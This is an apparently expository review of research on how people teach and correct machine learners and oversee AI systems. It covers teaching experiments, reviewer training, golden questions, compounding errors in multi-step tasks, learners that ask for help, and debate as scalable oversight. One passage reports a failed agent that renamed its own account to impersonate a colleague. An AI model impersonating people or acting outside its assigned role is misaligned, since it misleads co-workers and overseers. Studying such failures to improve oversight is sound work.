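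*When teaching breaks down*, by Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, describes a simple task in which adults failed to teach newcomers, even though the teachers were confident that they had succeeded and their examples were of high quality. The teachers didn't address some hypotheses that newcomers considered plausible. Teachers can only choose examples to rule out the wrong hypotheses they think of, and these teachers hadn't thought of them all.

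Other evidence shows that people can keep track of what a learner believes. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples. They found that regions involved in thinking about other minds represented the learners' beliefs.

*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people make the effort. In the task, a learner moves from the top to the bottom of a map of circles joined by one-way links. Each circle holds points, and the learner tries to collect as many as possible but knows only some of the links. The participant acts as the teacher, who sees the whole map and one route the learner took, then reveals a single link.

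A careful teacher can use the route to work out what the learner doesn't know. In one example, the learner's route scores 4 points and ends on a circle worth 1, although the previous circle also leads to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that link would have used it, so revealing it raises the score to 6. A quicker method is to reveal the link that joins the circles with the most points. This doesn't take the learner into account, so it can select a link that the learner has just used.

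Some people's choices fitted the careful method and others' fitted the shortcut. People used the shortcut partly out of habit. On later maps where it failed, people who had practised on maps where it worked did worse than those who had practised on maps where it was misleading. They got no feedback on their teaching, so they couldn't tell that it was failing. People taught better if they first had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know, and the improvement lasted after the researchers removed this step.

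Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the same maps to language models released up to 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of them scored close to the best possible teacher. Their choices fitted the careful method better than the shortcut, and most had trouble with the same maps as people did. Marking unknown links first didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse, even though the links they marked were sensible.

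The language models may have scored well without reasoning about the learner, because a more elaborate shortcut that accounted for the route could lead to the same choices. The maps were also small, and the learner always took the best route it knew. Even so, the results make it worth trying a language model to suggest which error a reviewer should correct, especially when the reviewer is in a hurry and likely to rely on a shortcut.

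### How a robot's record affects the corrections it gets

People also adjust their corrections to how well the learner has been doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to each supervise 64 moves by a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they liked. Without correction, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded on 75% of its moves and the incompetent version on 25%.

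The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Some participants saw short, efficient movements. Others saw "legible" movements, which exaggerated the direction of the target so that a person could recognize the target early. Still others saw illegible movements, which headed towards other targets first. Participants believed the robot was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full payment.

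Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and miss more of its errors. The opposite happened:

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |

When the robot moved efficiently or legibly, people also stepped in about a second earlier if it was competent. Roughly 15% of the arm's path remained when they did, compared with less than 5% for the incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a competent robot and reacted to any sign of a mistake, while they gave an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, but tiredness is a less likely explanation for the missed ones, because people missed more in the first half of the session than in the second.

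Legible movement did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. Greater physical effort went with slightly more precise corrections, but this link was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved efficiently.

If a robot treats these people's silence as approval, it could learn that failed moves are acceptable. The missed-correction rates imply that about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected moves were failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, so they advise against relying on silence when a robot is competent. Those percentages don't fit the missed-correction rates, which suggest that silence is less reliable when the robot is incompetent.

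The experiment had only ten people for each combination of competence and movement. A reviewer who stops reading the outputs of a system that is usually right could miss more of its errors, but this experiment couldn't detect that because its participants watched every move.

### Reasonable choices and mistakes

A teacher can reasonably depart from the theoretically optimal examples if doing so would help with a learner the teacher has good reason to expect. The departure is a mistake if other examples would have taken no more effort and worked at least as well with every such learner.

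By this test, starting with clear cases and giving more than two examples are both reasonable when the learner may be using the wrong feature and the teacher can't find a matched pair. Fixing the most glaring error is partly justified for the same reason. It is usually less informative than fixing a subtler error if the system already uses the right feature, but it may be safer when that is in doubt. Once the system handles clear cases correctly, reviewers waste effort by giving more feedback on them.

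Working along the ruler from one end is harder to defend. If the teacher finishes the sequence, a version-space learner is left with the same hypotheses as it would be with any other order. But if the lesson stops early, the learner may have seen only one label. Alternating between the two ends would use the same cards and avoid that risk.

Showing only positive examples is a mistake when the learner keeps every rule that fits, because the rule "everything is graspable" will always fit. The three people who did this also explained their reasons aloud, which could have made up for the missing negative examples with a robot that understood speech. A reviewer can't rely on explanations when the system learns only from labels.

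Teachers can also overlook a hypothesis that the learner finds plausible, and this mistake is hard for them to notice. The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' task felt confident, and the people who used the shortcut on the maps got no sign that it was failing. Both groups could have found the problem by checking what the learner did next.

Giving a poor system the benefit of the doubt is the most harmful of these habits for an overseer. As Wang and colleagues point out, an unnecessary correction still shows the system what the person wants, but an uncorrected failure can look like a success. A reviewer who is unsure whether an unreliable system's output will be acceptable should therefore lean towards correcting it, provided they know the right answer.

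## Training people to give more informative corrections

Few people who correct a machine have been taught how, and their habits suit some learners better than others. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) propose teaching guidance, instructions that steer people towards the examples most informative for a particular learner. The instructions depend on how the learner works, not on what someone wants to teach it, so a developer has to write them only once for each learner. Cakmak and Thomaz tested the idea in four online experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

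### Step-by-step instructions

In the first experiment, 160 people taught a virtual robot to recognize a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Each face had 8 or 16 features with two possible values, and two to eight of them mattered. Half of the people followed step-by-step instructions based on the same recipe that gave the smallest teaching set for the expense rules. The other half had no instructions but knew that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would earn extra pay. In each group, 20 people taught each of the four types of face.

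The robot classified a face only when all its remaining hypotheses agreed. Otherwise it answered "Not sure", which counted as wrong.

| | No instructions (80 people) | Step-by-step instructions (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's average accuracy after the fewest examples that could be enough (4 to 10) | 39% | 82% |
| People who taught the face completely | 17 | 41 |
| People who did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |

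The instructed group also spent less time teaching. The promise of extra pay evidently didn't tell people which examples to choose.

Only 17 of the 80 people followed the instructions perfectly, yet 57 reported no problems, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. Nine had trouble understanding the instructions and 14 had trouble carrying them out. All 14 said the difficulty was with the negative examples, where they had to change one relevant feature, show the face, change the feature back and move on to the next. One wrote, "It was a little hard to remember which ones had I switched already." Given the instructions, people came closer to ideal teaching when faces had eight features than when they had 16.

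An earlier study, *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, found the same weak point. Cakmak and Thomaz watched 24 uninstructed people teach the robot Simon what a "house" looks like. Nearly all began with a positive example, but only about a third of their negative examples were as informative as possible. In a follow-up with 20 people and a simulated robot, those who learned the ideal strategy could teach much faster.

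Better software could remove much of this difficulty by keeping the original face on the screen and starting each new example from it. For someone correcting an expenses system, the equivalent is a button that copies a claim so they can change one detail. Alternatively, the learner could take over finding the negative examples by asking about one feature at a time, as in the mixed-initiative experiment described earlier.

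### Advice to show borderline examples

People can be given step-by-step instructions only when the learner is simple enough for a teaching procedure to be known. In the other three experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz gave more general advice, telling people to vary the positive examples as much as possible and to pick negative examples that were almost positive. In two of these experiments, they also asked for positive examples that were easy to mistake for negative ones.

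| Task | People with advice | People without advice | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a type of face (16 features) | 40 | 40, from the first experiment | More accurate than no instructions, less accurate than step-by-step instructions |
| Telling polar bears from other animals in 50 photographs | 20 | 20 | Significantly more accurate after five examples, but no lasting difference |
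| Telling a hand-drawn α from other Greek letters | 20 | 20 | Significantly more accurate at the end, in less time on average |

In the task with faces, people complained that they didn't know how many examples to show or when to stop. Ten of the 40 had some difficulty with the advice. When eight features mattered, people with the advice took slightly longer and asked the robot more questions than people without it. The advice was easier to follow in the other two tasks, where 36 of the 40 people reported no problems.

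The photograph experiment left little room for lasting improvement. One well-chosen photograph of each kind was enough to classify all 50, and with so few photographs, people without advice eventually showed enough of them too. The handwriting result is stronger evidence because people had to draw their own examples and the researchers tested the system on gestures by 20 other people.

The photographs also show how advice to choose borderline cases can go wrong. People knew that the learner compared only colours, so they chose more animals in snow, which were hard cases for it. But they also favoured a picture of a panda, which looks like a polar bear to a person but was far from the borderline in the learner's measurements. Someone overseeing a language model knows much less about which examples the model treats as similar.

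Clear cases can be a better starting point than borderline ones when the learner may be using the wrong feature, as the study of graspable objects suggested. Developers should therefore test the advice to choose borderline cases on their own system before they teach it to anyone, and again after they replace the model.

### Practice with the ideal answer on the screen

Guidance tells people what to do, while practice with feedback also lets them discover their mistakes. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) tested this with 20 novices, ten of whom saw the ideal answers as they practised. The novices taught a small robot arm through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. A screen showed the position of the robot's hand and a proposed movement, and the person scored the movement with a slider. Each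 lesson consisted of eight scores, the fewest that could determine the eight weights the robot had to learn.

The practised skill was to reach a point. With distances in millimetres, the ideal score was

−0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²).

A movement of 30 mm that begins 40 mm from the target therefore scores −25, whatever its direction. The learner takes later scores into account, so it can learn that being closer is better even though movements towards the target don't score higher, as many people would expect them to. The penalty for long movements keeps the arm's motion smooth.

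Everyone first taught the robot to reach a point and then, as a second skill, to reach a line. They then practised the first skill in five phases:

1. Score movements of the same length that start equally far from the target and head towards it. All of them should get the same score.
2. Change only the direction of the movement, which should leave the score unchanged.
3. Change only the distance from the target.
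4. Change only the length of the movement.
5. Score random combinations.

The guided group saw a second bar with the ideal score beside their own. The control group went through the same phases without the second bar. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without help. The table shows how much the guided group's errors fell.

| | Practised skill (point) | New skill (line) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's scores | 83% lower | 64% lower |
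| Error in the robot's path | 89% lower | 70% lower, not significant (p = 0.27) |

The control group didn't improve significantly on either skill. The paper's headline result for transfer to a new skill is the 70% figure, but a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if training had no effect on the robot's path. Sun and colleagues suggest that path error is a poor measure for the second skill because several ways of reaching a line are equally good. That may be right, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

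The 64% drop in scoring error is better supported, but less firmly than its p-value of about five in a billion implies. The paper used a Wilcoxon test, which can't produce so small a value from before-and-after results for ten people. The calculation must have treated each person's eight scores as separate evidence, although someone who misunderstands the task will probably get all eight wrong in the same way. The paper also tests each group's change separately and doesn't report a direct comparison between the two groups.

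The new skill was also close to the old one. The penalty for long movements was identical, and the only change was that people judged distance to a line instead of to a point. The second test came straight after the training, so it's unknown whether the improvement would last. The study shows that novices can quickly learn to give a learner the feedback it needs, but because the researchers picked the movements to be scored, it doesn't test whether novices can learn to choose which cases deserve feedback.

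### Letting teachers see what the learner has learned

Sun and colleagues could display an ideal answer because they knew the right reward formula. Without one, a system can still show the teacher what the learner would currently do. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, had 30 people guide a robot arm by hand through a small maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area. The researchers measured efficiency as

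share of starting points from which the robot succeeds / number of demonstrations.

If four demonstrations let the robot succeed from 80% of 140 test points, the efficiency is 20%.

Each person taught under three conditions. With no feedback, median efficiency was 7.6%. When a display after each demonstration showed the robot's planned path from every test point, green for success and red for failure, efficiency rose to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it to 14%, which wasn't a significant further gain. The paper reports that the display improved efficiency by about 180%, but 13.4% is about 1.8 times 7.6%, an improvement of 76%.

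A display of every possible result is impractical for most tasks. In a second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger robot to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions, and they could watch only a few attempts. There were nine people in each group:

| What people watched during the lesson | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 |
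| A repeat of the plant they had just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 |
| Plants they chose themselves | 15.3% | 39 |
| The four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% | 6 |

Only the fixed test clearly helped. A repeat can't show whether the robot has learned to handle other plants, and people who chose their own tests didn't choose very informative ones. The one benefit of repeats was that nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant without correcting it, while the other groups each made three or four such errors.

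Efficiency per demonstration does not count the time people spend watching. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so watching five after every demonstration added about two minutes, and lessons were limited to 15 minutes. The group with the fixed test left the most plant positions unlearned, 827 in total compared with 499 for the group that watched nothing. They may have run out of time or stopped too early. An expenses system can run a hundred test claims in seconds, but someone still has to look at the results, so the display should show only which answers changed.

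Feedback about the learner doesn't always improve learning. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. People taught the first lesson without feedback. In the second, the character moved towards the bin it predicted before each object went into the correct one.

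- When the learner started with a strong belief that everything belonged in the nearest bin, feedback improved what it learned. Teachers noticed the problem and showed it more objects from the outer ring.
- When the learner started with no preference among rules, feedback made no difference to what it learned.
- When the learner couldn't perceive shape, feedback made the result worse. Teachers kept giving examples of the shape rule, which it had no way to learn.

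In the third case, people at least formed a more accurate idea of what the learner could do. Like the first learner, language models start with strong expectations from earlier training, so it may well help people to see the models' current answers. Because the lessons came in a fixed order, practice could explain part of the gain, although people couldn't see during the first lesson what the learner had understood.

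The signal also has to be clear. Huang and colleagues repeated the first case with 17 students and a real robot that looked towards the bin it predicted. Teaching improved only among the nine students who understood the look. The other eight read it as something else, such as a nod of acknowledgement. Almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head faster when it was more confident.

### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

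The studies so far gave teachers more information but did not try to change how they judged. Another approach asks people to judge in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. It applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the algorithm infers a reward function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is. The inference depends on an assumption about how people turn what they value into a choice. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm will misinterpret their choices.

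*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) focuses on two such assumptions, or preference models. The common one, partial return, is that people prefer the path with the higher score so far. The other, regret, is that they prefer the path with the better decisions. In the paper's game, a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose one path collects two coins in three moves while heading away from the destination, and another makes three moves straight towards it. The first has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second reflects better decisions.

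The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to one model or the other. They showed people each path's partial return or regret, trained them to work it out themselves, or only changed the question. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
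|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it to a second game, and those people did report more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to change people's choices, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. Training people to judge intuitively, without the arithmetic, might work better.

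Training people to follow a preference model more closely can make their answers less informative. After training in partial return, people's choices fitted the model much better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change which of two equally long paths scores higher, so the algorithm can't learn from comparing such paths whether a move gains or loses points. If it wrongly learns that each move earns a point, the vehicle can score more by continuing to drive than by reaching its destination. In most of the other conditions, the algorithm learned better reward functions from people whom the researchers had tried to influence.

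These results come from people who understood the game. In the first training experiment, the researchers discarded data from 19 of the 49 people because they failed checks of comprehension or attention. This removed nine of the 19 people in the partial-return group but only one of the 11 in the regret group. The researchers also treated each choice as separate evidence in their significance tests, although each person made about 50 choices.

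This training could be seen as telling people what to want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That was true almost by design in their experiments, because the researchers had told participants what everything was worth. People judging real outputs have their own values, and the wording of a question can leave some of those values out. For example, a reviewer who must say which expenses decision has "better immediate outcomes" can't record a worry that a lenient decision will encourage false claims next year.

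The reply therefore holds only if the algorithm treats each answer as a response to the question people were asked, and if other feedback covers what that question leaves out. The paper suggests collecting both kinds of answer. Answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Developers should also let the same people judge the finished system in their own words. If they dislike what it does even though they answered as they were trained to, the training has made their answers misrepresent what they want.

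### Copying what experts do

A possibly simpler approach is to watch experienced teachers and pass on their habits. In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos observed six experts building text classifiers. The experts began by finding clear positive examples with a keyword search and varied negative ones by random sampling. They then labelled articles that the classifier was unsure about, looked for ones it got wrong, and checked its answers on new articles. They also gave it lists of keywords to explain their labels.

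The researchers turned these habits into pop-up tips, such as "label ten articles near the boundary". They gave 24 beginners 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles, either with or without the tips. Everyone had already watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz. The table shows F1 scores, which are lowered by both missed articles and false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1.

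| | Median F1 score |
|---|---|
| Experts (3) | 0.29 |
| Beginners with tips | 0.24 |
| Beginners without tips | 0.22 |

The difference between the two groups of beginners wasn't significant (p = 0.34). Those with tips rated mental demand lower, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.09). The tips could still have a small benefit, since the groups were small and even the experts had too little time to build a good classifier.

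In the faces experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz worked out which examples their learner needed and taught people to supply them. Wall and colleagues instead passed on what experts did, without measuring how much each habit helped the classifier. They concluded that keyword quality mattered more than the order of the steps, but most of their tips dealt with which article to look at next or when to write a keyword list, not how to write a good one. Some beginners also felt that the tips arrived before they had finished what they were doing.

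### Hidden test questions and bonuses

Training won't help if reviewers don't try. Companies that pay people to label data often check their effort with golden questions, which are hidden test questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use them when people compare answers from language models. In its scheme, annotators receive a basic wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on the golden questions.

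Their theory compares this scheme with an ideal one in which the company observes effort directly. In the worst case, the company's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially. But as the test becomes more precise, annotators can aim closer to the pass mark and save effort without much risk to the bonus.

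The answer to a golden question must be certain, or careful people will be penalized for disagreeing with it. The question should also look like the others, or people will make an effort only when they spot it. Liu and colleagues select such questions with a reward model, an AI system that predicts which answer people will prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the 10% of answer pairs where it was most confident.

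They tested the golden questions on 90 annotators and compared them with a common alternative, items such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of question, they divided annotators into those who got all the hidden items right and those who missed at least one. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on ordinary items was larger with the golden questions, so these are better at identifying careful annotators. The comparison doesn't show whether a bonus makes anyone more careful.

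Another drawback of golden questions is that they use cases with obvious answers, while the most informative correction may concern a borderline case. A reviewer whose pay depends on agreement with an answer key has little reason to look for difficult errors. A better hidden test would be an output with two known errors, where correcting one would teach the system much more than correcting the other. The company could then reward reviewers for correcting the more informative error, provided it also rewards them for reporting errors that could cause harm.

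Liu and colleagues' annotators did the work most similar to an AI overseer's, but the study measured the accuracy of their labels, not how much a model would learn from them. None of these trials trained people who supervise language models or coding agents and then measured whether their corrections became more informative. The evidence for training such people comes from simpler learners, so an organization that tries it should measure the results.

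### A training procedure with a test on an unseen task

The procedure below needs two tasks for the same system, both with known right answers. Reviewers could practice on one task, such as checking meal claims, and be tested on another they didn't see during training, such as sorting customer complaints. The unseen task should use a different rule from the practice task, because reaching a line was too similar to reaching a point to be a demanding test.

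1. **Find out what helps this system.** Apply different corrections to fresh copies of the system and measure how much each one improves its accuracy on other cases. Compare borderline errors with glaring ones, and short corrections with full ones. Turn the clearest patterns into three or four instructions.
2. **Test everyone on both tasks.** Give each reviewer the same 40 outputs and a fixed amount of time to correct up to five of them. Apply each person's corrections to a fresh copy of the system and measure its accuracy on cases that nobody has corrected.
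3. **Divide the reviewers at random.** Both groups practise for equally long on the same outputs, but only the trained group receives instructions and feedback.
4. **Practise one decision at a time.** Reviewers first choose between two errors in the same output, then choose the form of the correction, and finally do both with new outputs. After each correction, show which answers changed on a fixed set of varied test cases, and what a better correction would have achieved. Keep the original output beside the edited copy.
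5. **Test everyone again, starting with the unseen task.** Use new outputs and remove the instructions and feedback. Repeat the test a month later.
6. **Compare the two groups' improvements.** Give each reviewer a single score per test, so that several corrections from one person don't count as independent evidence.

A reviewer's score in each test is the share of the possible improvement that their corrections achieved:

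(accuracy after the reviewer's corrections − accuracy before) / (accuracy after the best corrections − accuracy before).

Suppose the system starts at 70% accuracy. A reviewer's five corrections raise it to 76%, and the best five that a greedy search can find raise it to 82%. The reviewer scores 0.5 because their corrections produce half the gain. If correcting five randomly chosen errors raises accuracy to 73%, random choice scores 0.25, which serves as a baseline. Since language models can respond differently to the same training, developers should update several copies with each set of corrections and average the results.

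The number of reviewers needed depends on how large an effect the organization wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

16/(difference between the groups / standard deviation)²

people. In the faces experiment, the difference in accuracy was 43 percentage points and the standard deviation about 32, so about nine people per group would have been enough. An effect half that size would take about 35. With only ten per group, as in Sun and colleagues' study, a trial will usually miss moderate effects.

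If the trained group improves only on meal claims, its members have probably learned about meal claims and not about the system, so the training needs more varied tasks. If they do well during practice but not in the final test, the feedback display probably produced the good practice results, and the organization should build it into the reviewers' everyday tools. If neither group improves but both do better than random choice, the reviewers may already be choosing well, and the training time would be better spent reading more outputs.

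## Budgeting for longer and more complex tasks

The number of corrections one task needs can be a poor guide to how many a harder task will need. Tasks can become harder in several ways, and each increases the need for human attention at a different rate.

### What makes a task harder

Suppose 100 pieces of human feedback are enough for an expenses system's current task. The table shows how many it would need if one aspect of the task doubled and that number grew as fast as the theoretical limit.

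| What doubles | How the limit grows | Feedback needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that the rules can use | With the logarithm of the number of possible rules | 200 | Theorem about the halving algorithm |
| Parts of each output that could be wrong | In proportion | 200 | Theorem that allows for the least helpful choice of errors |
| Possible answers, from 100 to 200 | Not at all if reviewers give the right answer, or as *k* log *k* if they only reject wrong ones | 100 or 230 | Theorem, if people report errors symmetrically and the Littlestone dimension stays the same |
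| Strictness, from 1% errors to 0.5% | As 1/error | 200 | Theorem about random spot checks |
| Steps in the task | In proportion, or as the square | 200 or 400 | Theorems about learning from demonstrations |
| Features, strictness and steps together | As the product | 800 or 1,600 | Theorem about learning from demonstrations |
| All five | As the product | 1,600 to 7,400 | Extrapolation |

Doubling the number of features far more than doubles the number of possible rules, but each doubling of the rules adds only one to the maximum number of mistakes the halving algorithm can make. A company can therefore let a system consider many more rules with few extra corrections, whereas making the error limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many spot checks.

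The figures in the table apply the theorems' growth rates to an assumed starting point of 100. They are upper limits, so a real system may need less. Multiplying features, strictness and steps together is well supported, because *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a single bound that contains all three. No theorem combines all five, and the separate bounds count different things, such as corrections, rejections and complete demonstrations.

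The figures for steps are based on a fixed number of allowed mistakes per task. If a task twice as long is allowed twice as many mistakes, the number of demonstrations needed stays at 100 or rises to 200. The hours needed grow faster than the number of demonstrations, because a demonstration with twice as many steps takes about twice as long to give.

### Why mistakes compound

When a system works through a task in steps, its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. If an expenses agent files a receipt under the wrong employee at step 3, every later step starts from a record that no expert would have produced. A system trained only on expert demonstrations has no training examples of such records, so it is more likely to make further mistakes.

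Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a task has *T* steps and the learner makes a mistake in a share ε of the situations the expert reaches, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most *T*ε. It can then make mistakes at up to *T* steps, so its expected number of extra mistakes is at most *T*²ε.

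Some tasks do behave this badly. Suppose a system tracks whether an account is open or frozen, and works out each new status from its own previous answer. After one error, all its answers are wrong until a second error reverses the first. The table uses a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen, with an error rate of 0.1% per step.

| Steps | Expected mistakes, working alone | Expected mistakes if a person restores the right status after each step |
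|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 284 | 1 |

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It gives the learner practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
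3. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier ones and trains again.
4. The learner and expert repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then keep the version that does best in a separate test.

Early versions of the system can get into situations that later versions will never reach, so the expert may take control for part of the first few rounds.

The new bound on extra cost is about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches itself. The factor *u* is the most extra cost a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expenses agent opens the wrong folder, an expert can fix that in a step or two, so *u* is small and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the agent deletes the only copy of the year's receipts, an expert may be unable to rescue any of the remaining steps, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound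 is no better than before.

Human work can grow faster than linearly even when mistakes grow linearly. With a limited number of runs, the proof requires on the order of *T*² runs, and the expert must answer at every step of each one. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to roughly the order of *T* runs.

Foster and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can sometimes do as well, using an argument about whole tasks instead of single steps. In the example with 59,049 possible expense rules, assume the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Then, with 95% confidence, any rule that matches the expert throughout 1,400 demonstrations will also match throughout at least 99% of new tasks. In those tasks the learner never departs from what the expert would do, so mistakes can't compound. Even if it goes wrong at every step in the other 1%, it averages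 at most one mistake per 100-step task. Keeping to that average in 200-step tasks takes 2,800 demonstrations, which is twice as many rather than four times as many.

The general version of this result applies to a learner that uses the same rule at every step and trains with logarithmic loss, a penalty that is larger the less likely the learner thought the expert's action was. If each step has its own rule, the logarithm of the number of possible combinations of rules grows with the number of steps, and the total needed again grows quadratically. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert makes different choices in identical situations, though growth can become linear again if mistakes are easy to recover from.

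Foster and colleagues prove that, when the conditions for linear growth hold, correcting the learner's own attempts can't improve on demonstrations without further assumptions. They still think such corrections probably help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. Human experts seldom make exactly the same choice every time, so someone overseeing a language-model agent shouldn't count on those conditions holding.

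### Where long runs go wrong

Records of failed AI agents show that a mistake and its effects can be far apart. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply.

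The researchers analyzed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In half of them, the original error came within the first 18% of the run. The median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something had contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to the agent's state just before the error would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

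An overseer who reads only the end of a long run will therefore usually see a symptom of an earlier mistake. An overseer with time for two short checks could read the plan at the start and look for ignored evidence about a fifth of the way through. The study can't show how many successful runs these checks would interrupt unnecessarily, because it covers only failures. A language model also did the analysis, with a separate copy reading each run.

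### Learners that ask for help

A learner can ask for help before it acts, instead of waiting for someone to notice a mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this approach for mistakes that nobody can undo. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision to get the probability of avoiding it throughout the task. Their goal is a learner that is almost as safe as its mentor overall but asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

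No algorithm can, in general, avoid catastrophe while asking only a few questions. For example, suppose the possible situations are points on a line divided into many sections, each with its own safe action, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough decisions these risks make a catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

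Plaut and colleagues prove that the goal is achievable under two conditions:

- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is also enough if no small group of situations comes up too often.
- **Advice carries over to similar situations.** If the learner uses advice that the mentor gave for a different situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two.

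The algorithm asks the mentor some of its questions at random and uses the answers to decide which policies to trust. Otherwise, it picks one of the more trusted policies and looks up the action it recommends. If the present situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has chosen that action, the algorithm asks the mentor before acting. This differs from uncertainty sampling, because a learner can be confident about a situation unlike any it has asked about.

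As the number of decisions grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of questions approach zero. But the share can fall extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation and there are *T* decisions, the algorithm asks at random with probability

1/*T*^(1/(4*n* + 2)).

Over a million decisions, this probability is 10% with one number per situation and 72% with ten. To halve it, the learner needs 64 times as many decisions with one number and about 4.4 trillion times as many with ten. Questions about unfamiliar situations add to these figures. A mentor for a system with even ten relevant features should therefore expect frequent questions, unless the designers can find a description with fewer numbers that still satisfies the second condition.

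The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless learner. The comparison is with what the mentor would have done in the same situations, so it leaves out the harm a learner does by getting into worse ones. Plaut and colleagues raise this problem but don't solve it.

### Letting a second AI system find the mistake

Longer tasks might not need more human work if another AI system found the step that needs checking. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the number of human judgments per debate can stay constant no matter how long the underlying computation is.

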